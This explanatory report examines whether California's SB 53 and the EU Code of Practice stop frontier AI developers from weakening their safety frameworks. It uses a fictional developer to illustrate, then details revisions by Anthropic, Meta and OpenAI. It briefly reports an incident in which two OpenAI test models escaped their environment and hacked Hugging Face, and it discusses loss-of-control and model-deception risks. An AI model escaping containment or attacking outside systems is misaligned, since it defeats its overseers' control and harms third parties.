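# Do publication duties stop AI developers from weakening their safety frameworks?

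## What is a safety framework, and what counts as weakening it?

A safety framework is a document in which a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) sets out how it will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release, and what it will do if so. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks address catastrophic dangers, chiefly help with biological or chemical weapons and with serious cyberattacks, and most also cover AI that automates AI research or escapes human control. California and the European Union now require developers to have such frameworks and to explain changes to them, but developers still choose most of the content and revise it often. Judging whether these legal duties keep developers from promising less over time first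 requires a way to tell when they have promised less.

### The if-then structure

Most frameworks are built from if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives the general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and it will delay release or even development until it does. Suppose a fictional developer called Larkfield publishes the following.

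> Before each release we will test the model's ability to help with biological weapons and to carry out cyberattacks. If more than one in ten novices complete our practice laboratory exercise with the model's help, or if the model breaks into our test network unaided, it requires Level 3 safeguards, and we will not release it until they are in place. Level 3 safeguards are filters that block dangerous answers, an attempt by an outside team to break the filters, and storage for the model's weights that a criminal group could not break into. We will publish the test results.

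Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model and remove its refusals, so frameworks cover theft as well as misuse.

Each of Larkfield's two tests has a capability threshold. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use the term for a capability, set in advance, at which a developer deems additional safety measures necessary. On their account, a developer may release a model if it falls short of the threshold, or if it reaches the threshold and the safeguards are adequate. They also note that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk, which helps explain why developers define thresholds in terms of capability.

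The laboratory exercise is an evaluation that stands in for an experiment nobody can run. The ideal experiment in the Carnegie Endowment paper would give determined novices a model and basic equipment, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Researchers instead use laboratory work on something harmless or, much more often, questions that are easier than the real task. A poor score on those questions is decent evidence that a model is not dangerous, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it is.

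Level 3 is a safeguard level, a set of protections that Larkfield must have once a model reaches a threshold. The consequence of lacking those protections is that Larkfield will not release the model. Without that commitment, the framework would attach no consequence to a missing safeguard. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They hold that a developer should commit to pausing development or deployment whenever it cannot reach the required level of control. Some real frameworks lack parts that Larkfield's has. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the same twelve developers' documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It lists nine with capability thresholds, nine with conditions for halting deployment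 and eight with conditions for halting development.

### Where the documents came from

METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. According to Anthropic (2026), the post that announced version 3.0 of the policy, the original set out AI Safety Levels (ASL), with ASL-3 requiring stricter safeguards than ASL-2 for more capable models. The company defined those two levels in some detail but deliberately left the higher ones largely blank, because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

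Governments then took up the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the UK government announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary text it sponsored with South Korea. According to the archived copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed that their approaches might evolve, and promised to tell the public about any changes and explain them. The duty to explain a change therefore began as a voluntary promise, about a year and a half before it became law in California.

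Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, twelve developers had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

All twelve developers provide for updates to their safety frameworks, and OpenAI labelled its first version "Beta". The index in METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4.

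### When a change is material

With so many versions, most edits will be trivial, so we need a rule for identifying the rest. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how much of the change developers disclose, provides one. It examines commitments, which are statements in which the developer binds itself to a practice, however loosely. "We may consult outside experts" counts as a commitment, but a description of the risks or a report of a test the company has already run does not. A change to a commitment is material if it alters at least one of six dimensions.

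| Dimension | What it settles | In Larkfield's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which risks, models or activities the commitment covers | Biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| Trigger | When the duty applies | More than one in ten novices succeed, or the model breaks into the test network |
| Actor | Who does the work or takes the decision | An outside team tries to break the filters |
| Strength of obligation | How firmly the developer binds itself | "We will" |
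| Disclosure | What the developer reveals, and to whom | Larkfield publishes the test results |
| Consequence | What a given result obliges the developer to do | No release without Level 3 safeguards |

Rewording a commitment without changing its force is not a material change, and neither is moving a paragraph to another section. Zhu treats a list that follows "including" as defining what the commitment covers, so dropping an item is material, but treats a list that follows "for example" as illustrating a rule that applies without it.

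Three simpler measures would have worked less well. Counting every edit would have filled the count with typographical fixes. Scoring each version against an outside rubric would have measured how good the framework is and missed any commitment the rubric left out. Tracking only the verbs would have missed changes of scope, actor and consequence, which account for most of the material changes Zhu found.

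The verbs do matter, and for them Zhu uses a ladder with four rungs, strongest at the top:

1. "must", "will", "commit to", or the plain present tense ("we test every model")
2. "intend to", "aim to", "expect to"
3. "may", "could", "consider"
4. "recommend", "encourage"

Statements in the plain present tense belong on the top rung because in a policy document they express a standing practice. The drop from the second rung to the third is larger than it looks, because readers can at least ask whether a company tried to do what it "aims to" do, while a company that says it "may" do something hasn't broken its word if it never does it.

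A weakening is a material change that commits the developer to less than before. Some edits strengthen a framework in one respect and weaken it in another, such as a lower threshold combined with a softer verb. Zhu counts these as weakenings and flags them, which is debatable because it biases any total towards weakening.

### Five ways to weaken Larkfield's framework

The crudest way to weaken a framework is to drop a risk category. Larkfield's opening sentence becomes "Before each release we will test the model for its ability to help with biological weapons", with no mention of cyberattacks, and the network test is also removed. Under the new version, a model that can break into company networks triggers nothing. Readers who compare the two versions will spot the omission, but those who see only the new one have no reason to suspect it.

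Making a threshold vaguer weakens a framework, though this is harder to judge because a company might apply the new wording more strictly than the old. Suppose Larkfield replaces its one-in-ten figure with "if the model gives novices significant help with laboratory work". It might then call one success in twenty significant, but the text no longer requires it to count even a result of 12 per cent. Under the old wording that result crossed the threshold, and an outsider who saw it could say so, whereas now Larkfield decides. The framework therefore commits the company to less, however it uses its discretion. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul signatories' agreement that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

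Larkfield could instead keep the threshold but weaken the verb, changing "We will not release it until those safeguards are in place" to "We aim to have those safeguards in place before release". If it then missed its target and released the model anyway, it would have broken no commitment. "We may delay release until those safeguards are in place" would be weaker still. Stelling and colleagues scored "we may consider" lower than "we will". They argue that one purpose of a framework is to specify practices before a danger materialises, so that staff, regulators and the public can examine them in time. They accept, though, that discretion may be pragmatic while the technical questions remain so uncertain.

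Redefining a safeguard level is the easiest of the five to miss, because the wording of the commitment doesn't change. Larkfield's framework still contains the sentence "The model requires Level 3 safeguards", but it now defines those safeguards as "filters that block dangerous answers, and an attempt by our own staff to break them". The definition no longer includes the outside team or the secure storage. Larkfield can still truthfully tell a journalist that its dangerous models require Level 3 safeguards.

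Finally, a developer can relocate a commitment by moving it out of the framework. Larkfield could move "We will publish the test results" into a separate transparency policy, or into a chapter of advice to the industry, where it becomes "Developers should publish their test results". The advice does not bind anyone, including Larkfield. With the separate policy, Larkfield gives up little if the policy is public, equally firm and no easier to change, but quite a lot if the company can rewrite or withdraw it without notice. Zhu counts both cases as relocation and adds them to the weakened and removed commitments, so readers cannot tell from the label alone how much the developer has given up.

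### Text and practice

These are all changes to wording. A framework can get weaker while the company's conduct stays the same or improves. Larkfield, for instance, might delete the outside team from its text but keep hiring one. Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause from its framework in February 2026, but in November it still paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, adds that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the pause if the company's progress by January did not satisfy him. One pause is weak evidence of a company's general practice, and a chief executive who can decide whether to extend a pause can also decide to end it.

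A company can also fail to do what its framework says. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing. Stelling and colleagues cite this case as a limitation of their scores, which take each framework at face value. The scores may underrate a company with strong safety habits and a sparse document, and overrate one with a detailed document and poor follow-through. They point out that outsiders can't tell the two apart without independent audits. Inferring anything about conduct from a revised sentence therefore calls for caution. The wording still matters, because outsiders can hold a company to what it wrote but not to habits it never disclosed.

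### Weaker is not always worse

Larkfield's laboratory test lacks a control group. If 12 per cent of novices finish the exercise with the model's help and 11 per cent finish it with a search engine, the model crosses the threshold even though it has added almost nothing. A sensible reviser would change the trigger to "if the share of novices who complete the exercise is more than ten percentage points higher with the model than with a search engine alone". Any model that crosses the new threshold also crosses the old one, but some models cross only the old one. The change is therefore a weakening by definition, although most people would agree that it is also an improvement.

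Supporters of frameworks expected to need such corrections. The Carnegie Endowment paper warns that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 "could look ill-conceived after just another year or two of learning". It even suggests including an escape clause in early voluntary commitments that would let a developer stop adhering if a rival that was not adhering came close to building more capable models. This is an early form of what can be called a competitor clause, a provision that lets a developer lower its safeguards, or judge its own risk more leniently, because of what rivals have released. The argument for such a clause is that restraint does little good if it only gives the lead to the least careful company. But Stelling and colleagues warn that if several developers measure their risk against one another, they could all lower their standards together.

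Some of the worry about early thresholds has proved justified. Anthropic reports that it found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Once its models could pass most of the quick biology tests, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not establish that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished. This is a defect in the if-then design, but it doesn't settle whether a revision should be stricter or looser. In the unclear cases Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and a company could write that practice into its framework as easily as it could loosen the threshold.

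Corrections are hard to assess because the company revising the rules has a commercial interest in finding that the strict ones were mistakes. Larkfield can defend its new threshold by publishing the control group's results, but it would need another argument for removing the outside team, and it may not have one. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without changelogs and stated reasons, observers cannot easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from a loosening of commitments. Someone who saw Larkfield's new threshold but not the 11 per cent figure would have to take the correction on trust.

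## What does the law require when a framework changes?

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a justification when they materially modify their safety frameworks. Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) agree to record how and why they changed theirs, but they give this explanation to a regulator, and the public may never read it. Both allow developers to weaken their commitments, though the EU Code sets a minimum that a weakened framework must still meet.

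### The duties in SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), as enacted, places the main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A developer above the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold doesn't need a framework, but it must publish a short report with each new model.

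If Larkfield passes both tests, it must write a framework, publish it conspicuously on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe Larkfield's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of third parties to assess risk, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from models it uses only internally. Another of the ten is how Larkfield updates the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update.

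The developer chooses what to promise on each subject. The law does not specify standards or methods, but it obliges a company to follow whatever it has laid out (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Larkfield's "we will not release it" therefore becomes a legal duty, at least if it appears in the document that Larkfield designates for compliance, which may not be its best-known one.

Larkfield must also review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. A developer can face a civil penalty if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report a critical safety incident, makes a prohibited statement or departs from its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General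 can sue for it. For the smallest company these duties cover, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

SB 53 prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. It excuses statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Justifications for framework changes are not exempt, so Larkfield would be exposed to liability if it wrote that its own staff broke the filters as reliably as outsiders did when its records showed the opposite. It would run little risk by writing something true and vague. A justification that described every strengthened commitment but left out the weakened ones would be a harder case. The Attorney General could argue that the account as a whole was misleading, and Larkfield could respond that anyone could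 read the new text.

### What California leaves to the developer

SB 53 does not define "material modification". Zhu points out that the phrase applies to the framework as a whole, whereas the six dimensions in the previous section apply to single commitments. Suppose Larkfield edits its framework so that its own staff, rather than an outside team, try to break its filters. That commitment has changed materially because the actor has changed. Larkfield could still argue that one edit in a long document does not materially change the framework as a whole, and offer no justification.

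No agency is responsible for settling such disputes by regulation. Earlier drafts let the Attorney General make rules about some of the law's definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but the final version has the Department of Technology recommend updates to the Legislature instead. Those recommendations, due each year from January 2027, concern which models and developers the law covers, not what "material modification" means. The developer's interpretation of that phrase therefore stands unless the Attorney General sues and a court rejects it.

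The law does not prescribe the content of the justification either. A sentence such as "We updated our safeguards in light of operational experience" would arguably be enough. Larkfield would not have to list the changes, reproduce the old wording or publish evidence such as the control group's results. It also would not have to keep the old version online, so readers might have to find a copy elsewhere to identify the changes.

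Larkfield can revise its framework without notifying the state in advance or getting outside approval, and no official can reject the new text. Because the publication deadline falls after the modification, a weaker commitment could be in use for most of a month before outsiders learned of it. SB 53 does not settle whether the old or new wording binds the developer in the meantime.

The law also does not prohibit weakening a framework, and a developer that weakens its framework weakens its duty to comply with it. Larkfield would break the law if it released a model without its Level 3 safeguards while the text read "we will not release it until they are in place". It could lawfully release the model if it first changed the sentence to "we aim to have those safeguards in place before release" and published a reason. Legal liability thus gives a developer a motive to soften a strong commitment,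 or never to make one. But it also discourages the developer from ignoring a commitment that is still in the text, and a developer that changes the commitment instead must explain why in public.

The ten subjects somewhat limit how much a developer can remove. Larkfield could not delete its thresholds altogether, because the framework must describe how it defines and assesses them. But it could drop the outside team, because it only has to describe its approach to using third parties, and that approach could be to hire them when it sees fit.

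Compliance is also hard to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to do so, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing safety risks if they report a violation. That protection is more useful against a company that departs from its framework than against one that rewrites it, since the rewritten text is public anyway.

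### What signatories to the EU Code undertake

The EU Code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A company that does not sign must show that it complies in another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Seven of the twelve developers that had published frameworks by December 2025 are on the list: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025), and G42, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA are not on the list either.

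The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires more than California's yearly review. Signatories must assess their framework at least every twelve months, counting from when they place a model on the market. They must do so sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined, or will materially undermine, the framework's adequacy or their adherence to it. Such grounds can include a near miss or a material change in a model's capabilities. The assessment covers whether the framework suits the company's models now and over the next twelve months, and whether the company has followed it, including any lapses and the reasons for them. If Larkfield dropped a commitment, a regulator that obtained the assessment could check whether Larkfield had already been breaking it.

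Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". This duty applies whether or not the change is material, so Larkfield could not avoid it by deciding that replacing outsiders with staff was a minor edit. The changelog must also describe how the framework changed, so giving only a reason is not enough. However, Zhu argues that a line about a whole class of changes would satisfy the duty, and neither the EU Code nor SB 53 requires a developer to identify each commitment it altered.

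A company that has signed the EU Code must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, unredacted access to any update to its safety framework within five business days of confirming it. An update is confirmed once it has the approvals required by the company's own governance procedures. The AI Office therefore sees the new text only after the company has decided on the change, and the Code does not require the office's consent.

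### How much weakening the EU Code permits

A signatory's new framework can be weaker than its last one, but several provisions limit how weak. Updates must keep the framework "at least state-of-the-art". For four specified risks, the company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Larkfield's vaguer threshold, "significant help with laboratory work", would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. The EU Code itself also commits signatories to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Larkfield would still be bound by that commitment if it changed "we will not release it" to "we aim to" in its framework.

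The developer still decides what level of risk is acceptable. It has to justify its criteria and include a safety margin, but it can revise both. A developer that wanted more freedom would therefore do better to loosen the criteria than to change the verb in its commitment.

The standard set by "state of the art" can also change over time. The glossary defines the term as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, and defines best practice by what providers of the most advanced models accept at a given time. If those providers all relaxed their standards, best practice would weaken too, and a regulator would have to rely on the forefront of research to keep requirements from weakening. This is a version of the collective weakening that Stelling and colleagues warn about.

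The EU Code contains something close to a competitor clause. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for preventing theft, since a thief gains little from a model that is worse than a free one, but it means that a rival's open release can remove a developer's duty under the Code to protect its own weights.

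### The risks a framework must cover

California's definition of catastrophic risk has a high bar for harm. The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
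- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

The four specified risks in the EU Code overlap with these. They are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including those to public health and fundamental rights.

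The EU Code covers models that make cyberattacks easier for human criminals, while SB 53 covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. SB 53 therefore seems not to cover attacks in which a criminal closely directs the model's work. If Larkfield dropped cyberattacks from its framework, as in the first of the five weakenings above, it would breach the EU Code. In California it would probably have to keep thresholds for autonomous attacks, but it could drop those for help to human hackers. The Californian definition does not include manipulation, so a developer could remove it from a framework there without falling below any legal minimum.

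### What the public sees

In California, the public can read the framework itself, except for redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify any redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The state also receives summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

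Signatories to the EU Code must give the AI Office their whole framework, but they publish only a summarised version, with sensitive material removed, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The Code does not expressly require that summary to include the changelog. A signatory could therefore weaken a commitment, explain the change fully to the AI Office and publish a summary too general to show it. Mistral AI, for example, signed the Code but had not published a framework by late 2025. If it has a model with systemic risk, it must give the AI Office a framework, but the public may see only a summary or nothing.

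### What the Commission can enforce

The AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. During that time it received information from providers and held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, wherever the company is based.

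These powers are for enforcing the AI Act, and developers can use the EU Code to show that they comply with it. A signatory that omitted a changelog would weaken its evidence of compliance, but the Commission would presumably have to tie the omission to a breach of the Act before imposing a fine. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December 2026. It had sent both companies requests for information about AI agents that hacked outside organisations, not about revisions to frameworks.

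### SB 53 in late 2026

The same hacks exposed a gap in California's AI safety law, SB 53. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. State officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk.

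The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes amendments that OpenAI requested on 21 August. The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. At the time of the request, it was unclear whether the changes could pass before the legislative session ended ten days later. The outcome matters little for framework revisions, because OpenAI did not ask for any change to the duty to justify them.

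The session produced two laws on auditing, AB 1405 and SB 813. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), they set up a state-recognised framework for AI audits that includes independent verification organisations. These organisations might eventually do some of the checking that SB 53 lacks.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) credits California's SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois. The Next Web says both laws have stronger requirements than California's.

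A federal law could undo much of this. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. In August, Congress was deadlocked on the question, while the Trump administration was trying to stop states from acting alone. WilmerHale notes that leading AI executives met President Trump at the end of September and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight. In November, Singer and colleagues still treated SB 53 as in force, with many decisions about its implementation yet to be made. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and expects an opening in early 2027, when a new Congress arrives. If such a law displaced SB 53 without imposing its own revision duty, developers would no longer have to give Californians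 a justification for changing their frameworks.

| | California: SB 53 | European Union: EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| What must the developer publish? | The framework and each materially modified version, with any redactions justified | A summary of the framework and its updates, where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks |
| What must it explain? | Why it made a material modification | How and why it made any update |
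| By when? | Within 30 days | In a changelog with the update, which the AI Office must be able to see within five business days of confirmation |
| To whom? | The public | The AI Office |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the AI Act |
| Is weakening restricted? | No, though the framework must still address ten subjects | Not as such, though the framework must stay state-of-the-art and cover four specified risks |

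## What was weakened in 2024 and 2025?

Between October 2024 and September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all weakened some of the commitments in their frameworks. All five had promised at Seoul to explain such changes, but Meta and xAI explained none of theirs and the other three explained only some. Only the xAI and DeepMind revisions came after the AI Act's duties began to apply on 2 August 2025.

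### Anthropic

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing new ones, whenever they outgrew its safeguards. Version 2.0, of October 2024, changed this commitment. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve faster or simpler substitutes for those safeguards if the substitutes gave the same level of assurance.

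This weakened the consequence of a missing safeguard. If the substitutes are as good, nobody is less safe, but one of the two people who decide whether they are is the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's revenue. Anthropic gave up the general rule on pausing but kept a narrower one until 2026. Zhu quotes a passage from version 2.2 in which Anthropic still promised to pause training a model at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, until that security was in place.

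As far as Zhu could find, Anthropic did not announce that it had removed the general rule. Yet in the same version it promised to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log", according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a comparison of the two texts. The comparison also found that the policy's aim had narrowed from containment, which includes stopping a model from copying itself out of the company, to only security against theft.

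Anthropic was more open about its testing schedule. It disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (elicitation is drawing out the most a model can do). It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish a required sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for growth between tests, because it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. These reasons are plausible, and outsiders would probably not have learned of the lapses if Anthropic had not disclosed them, but in both cases the company missed a requirement and then relaxed it.

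In version 1.0, Anthropic also promised to stay one level ahead by defining its ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model. By version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic was instead promising to describe the safeguards for each threshold "as soon as feasible", and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. This moved the deadline back by a whole level, so Anthropic could now train and sell ASL-3 models for years without saying what ASL-4 would require.

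Anthropic does not mention this change in its notes on versions 2.1 and 2.2, so it probably dates from the 2024 rewrite. Version 2.1, from March 2025, partly kept the old promise. It added a threshold for models that substantially help state weapons programmes and split the threshold for automated AI research in two. Readers could therefore see which capabilities Anthropic expected to require ASL-4, but Anthropic put off specifying the ASL-4 safeguards until "a future update".

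Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government, from this requirement. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. ASL-3 security therefore no longer had to stop a skilled engineer who decided to sell the weights with no government involved, or an unskilled employee whom a foreign intelligence service was blackmailing.

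Anthropic called this "a minor revision" and published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. But the revision still redefined a safeguard level, because "this model requires ASL-3 security" now meant less protection than before. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 safeguards. Perhaps no company could honestly promise to stop such insiders, in which case the new text was more accurate. But a company has an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion just before the standard takes effect.

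The standard had already narrowed in another way. In version 1.0, ASL-3 security was also supposed to ensure that states could not steal the weights "without significant expense". In version 2.2, Anthropic summarises ASL-3 as protection against non-state attackers and leaves protection against states to ASL-4.

Anthropic also reversed its position on competitors. In a footnote to version 1.0, it ruled out measuring the danger of its models relative to other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Stelling and colleagues note that by version 2.2, Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

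### Meta

Meta published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. In late March it posted a different file under the same version number and date. Zhu compared the files and found two material changes.

Meta deleted the words "most advanced" and "match or" from the sentence that sets the framework's scope. The framework had covered models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, and it now covered only those that exceed them. Meta is often catching up with competitors, and a model that only matches theirs can still be dangerous. Meta also changed the trigger for withholding a model from a "catastrophic outcome" to a "threat scenario", one of the specific routes by which it thinks such an outcome could happen. This is weaker if the list of scenarios is incomplete, because a model that opened up a route Meta had not thought of might no longer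 trigger the rule.

Meta also changed an "i.e." to an "e.g." in its definition of "net new" harm, which turned a closed list into a set of examples. Zhu does not count this change as material. Meta published no account of any of the edits, so a reader who had saved the February file had no reason to download it again. Other developers also replaced files without changing the label, but in every other case Zhu found only corrections and similarly trivial edits.

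### OpenAI

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It could not release a model rated "high" in any of them until safeguards had lowered the rating to "medium". A model was rated "high" in persuasion if it could produce content as effective as the work of a "country-wide change agent". One of the framework's two worked examples involved a model that reached this level.

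OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats, and models that can survive and replicate on their own, to a list of "Research Categories", which it studies without setting thresholds for release. It removed persuasion from the framework.

OpenAI announced these changes and explained its reasoning. A tracked risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not meet these criteria and argued that many of its dangers need societal solutions. OpenAI said in the accompanying post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

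Those measures may reduce the harm, but none requires OpenAI to withhold a model for being too persuasive. OpenAI also introduced the five criteria in the same revision that applied them, which makes them less neutral than they look. The revision defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In the Beta, the corresponding phrase was harm to "many individuals". A model that swung a national election might cause neither the casualties nor the losses that the revision requires. OpenAI later included manipulation again in the document it wrote for legal compliance.

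Version 2 also introduced a competitor clause. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. OpenAI argues that such a release could raise the baseline risk so far that its own safeguards would achieve less. These conditions are stricter than the reason Anthropic gave for its own clause, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and its safeguards could be more protective than a careless competitor's without being very protective.

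The most sharply criticized change concerned fine-tuned models, which are given further training for a particular purpose. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the company was quietly reducing its commitments, and that its list of changes didn't mention that it had dropped its promise to test such models. The texts largely support him. In the Beta, OpenAI promised to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", which meant training a model for the dangerous task and seeing how well it did. In version 2, it promises to test a version that almost never refuses, and mentions fine-tuning as a step for models whose weights it will release.

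The difference matters because removing refusals reveals what a model will readily do, while further training can bring out abilities that prompting misses. OpenAI could reply that people who use a model through its website cannot retrain it. OpenAI listed "more detail on our capability elicitation approach" among its changes, but nobody could tell from that phrase that it had narrowed a commitment.

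A separate footnote says that models OpenAI distils (trains on another model's outputs), fine-tunes or compresses from a model below the "High" threshold will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This saves repeated work on near-identical models at a time when OpenAI was releasing models more often. However, testing is one of the main ways to find out that capability has increased. OpenAI's list of twelve changes does not include this footnote either.

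Several other commitments became weaker in the same revision.

| Subject | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | In OpenAI's list of changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for outsiders | OpenAI will "continue to enable external research and government access" | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them, "when available and feasible" | No |
| Audits of test results | Independent third parties will audit them | No such audits, though outside auditors still check security | No |
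| Search for unknown risks | A continuous process to identify new categories | Periodic review of the tracked categories | No |
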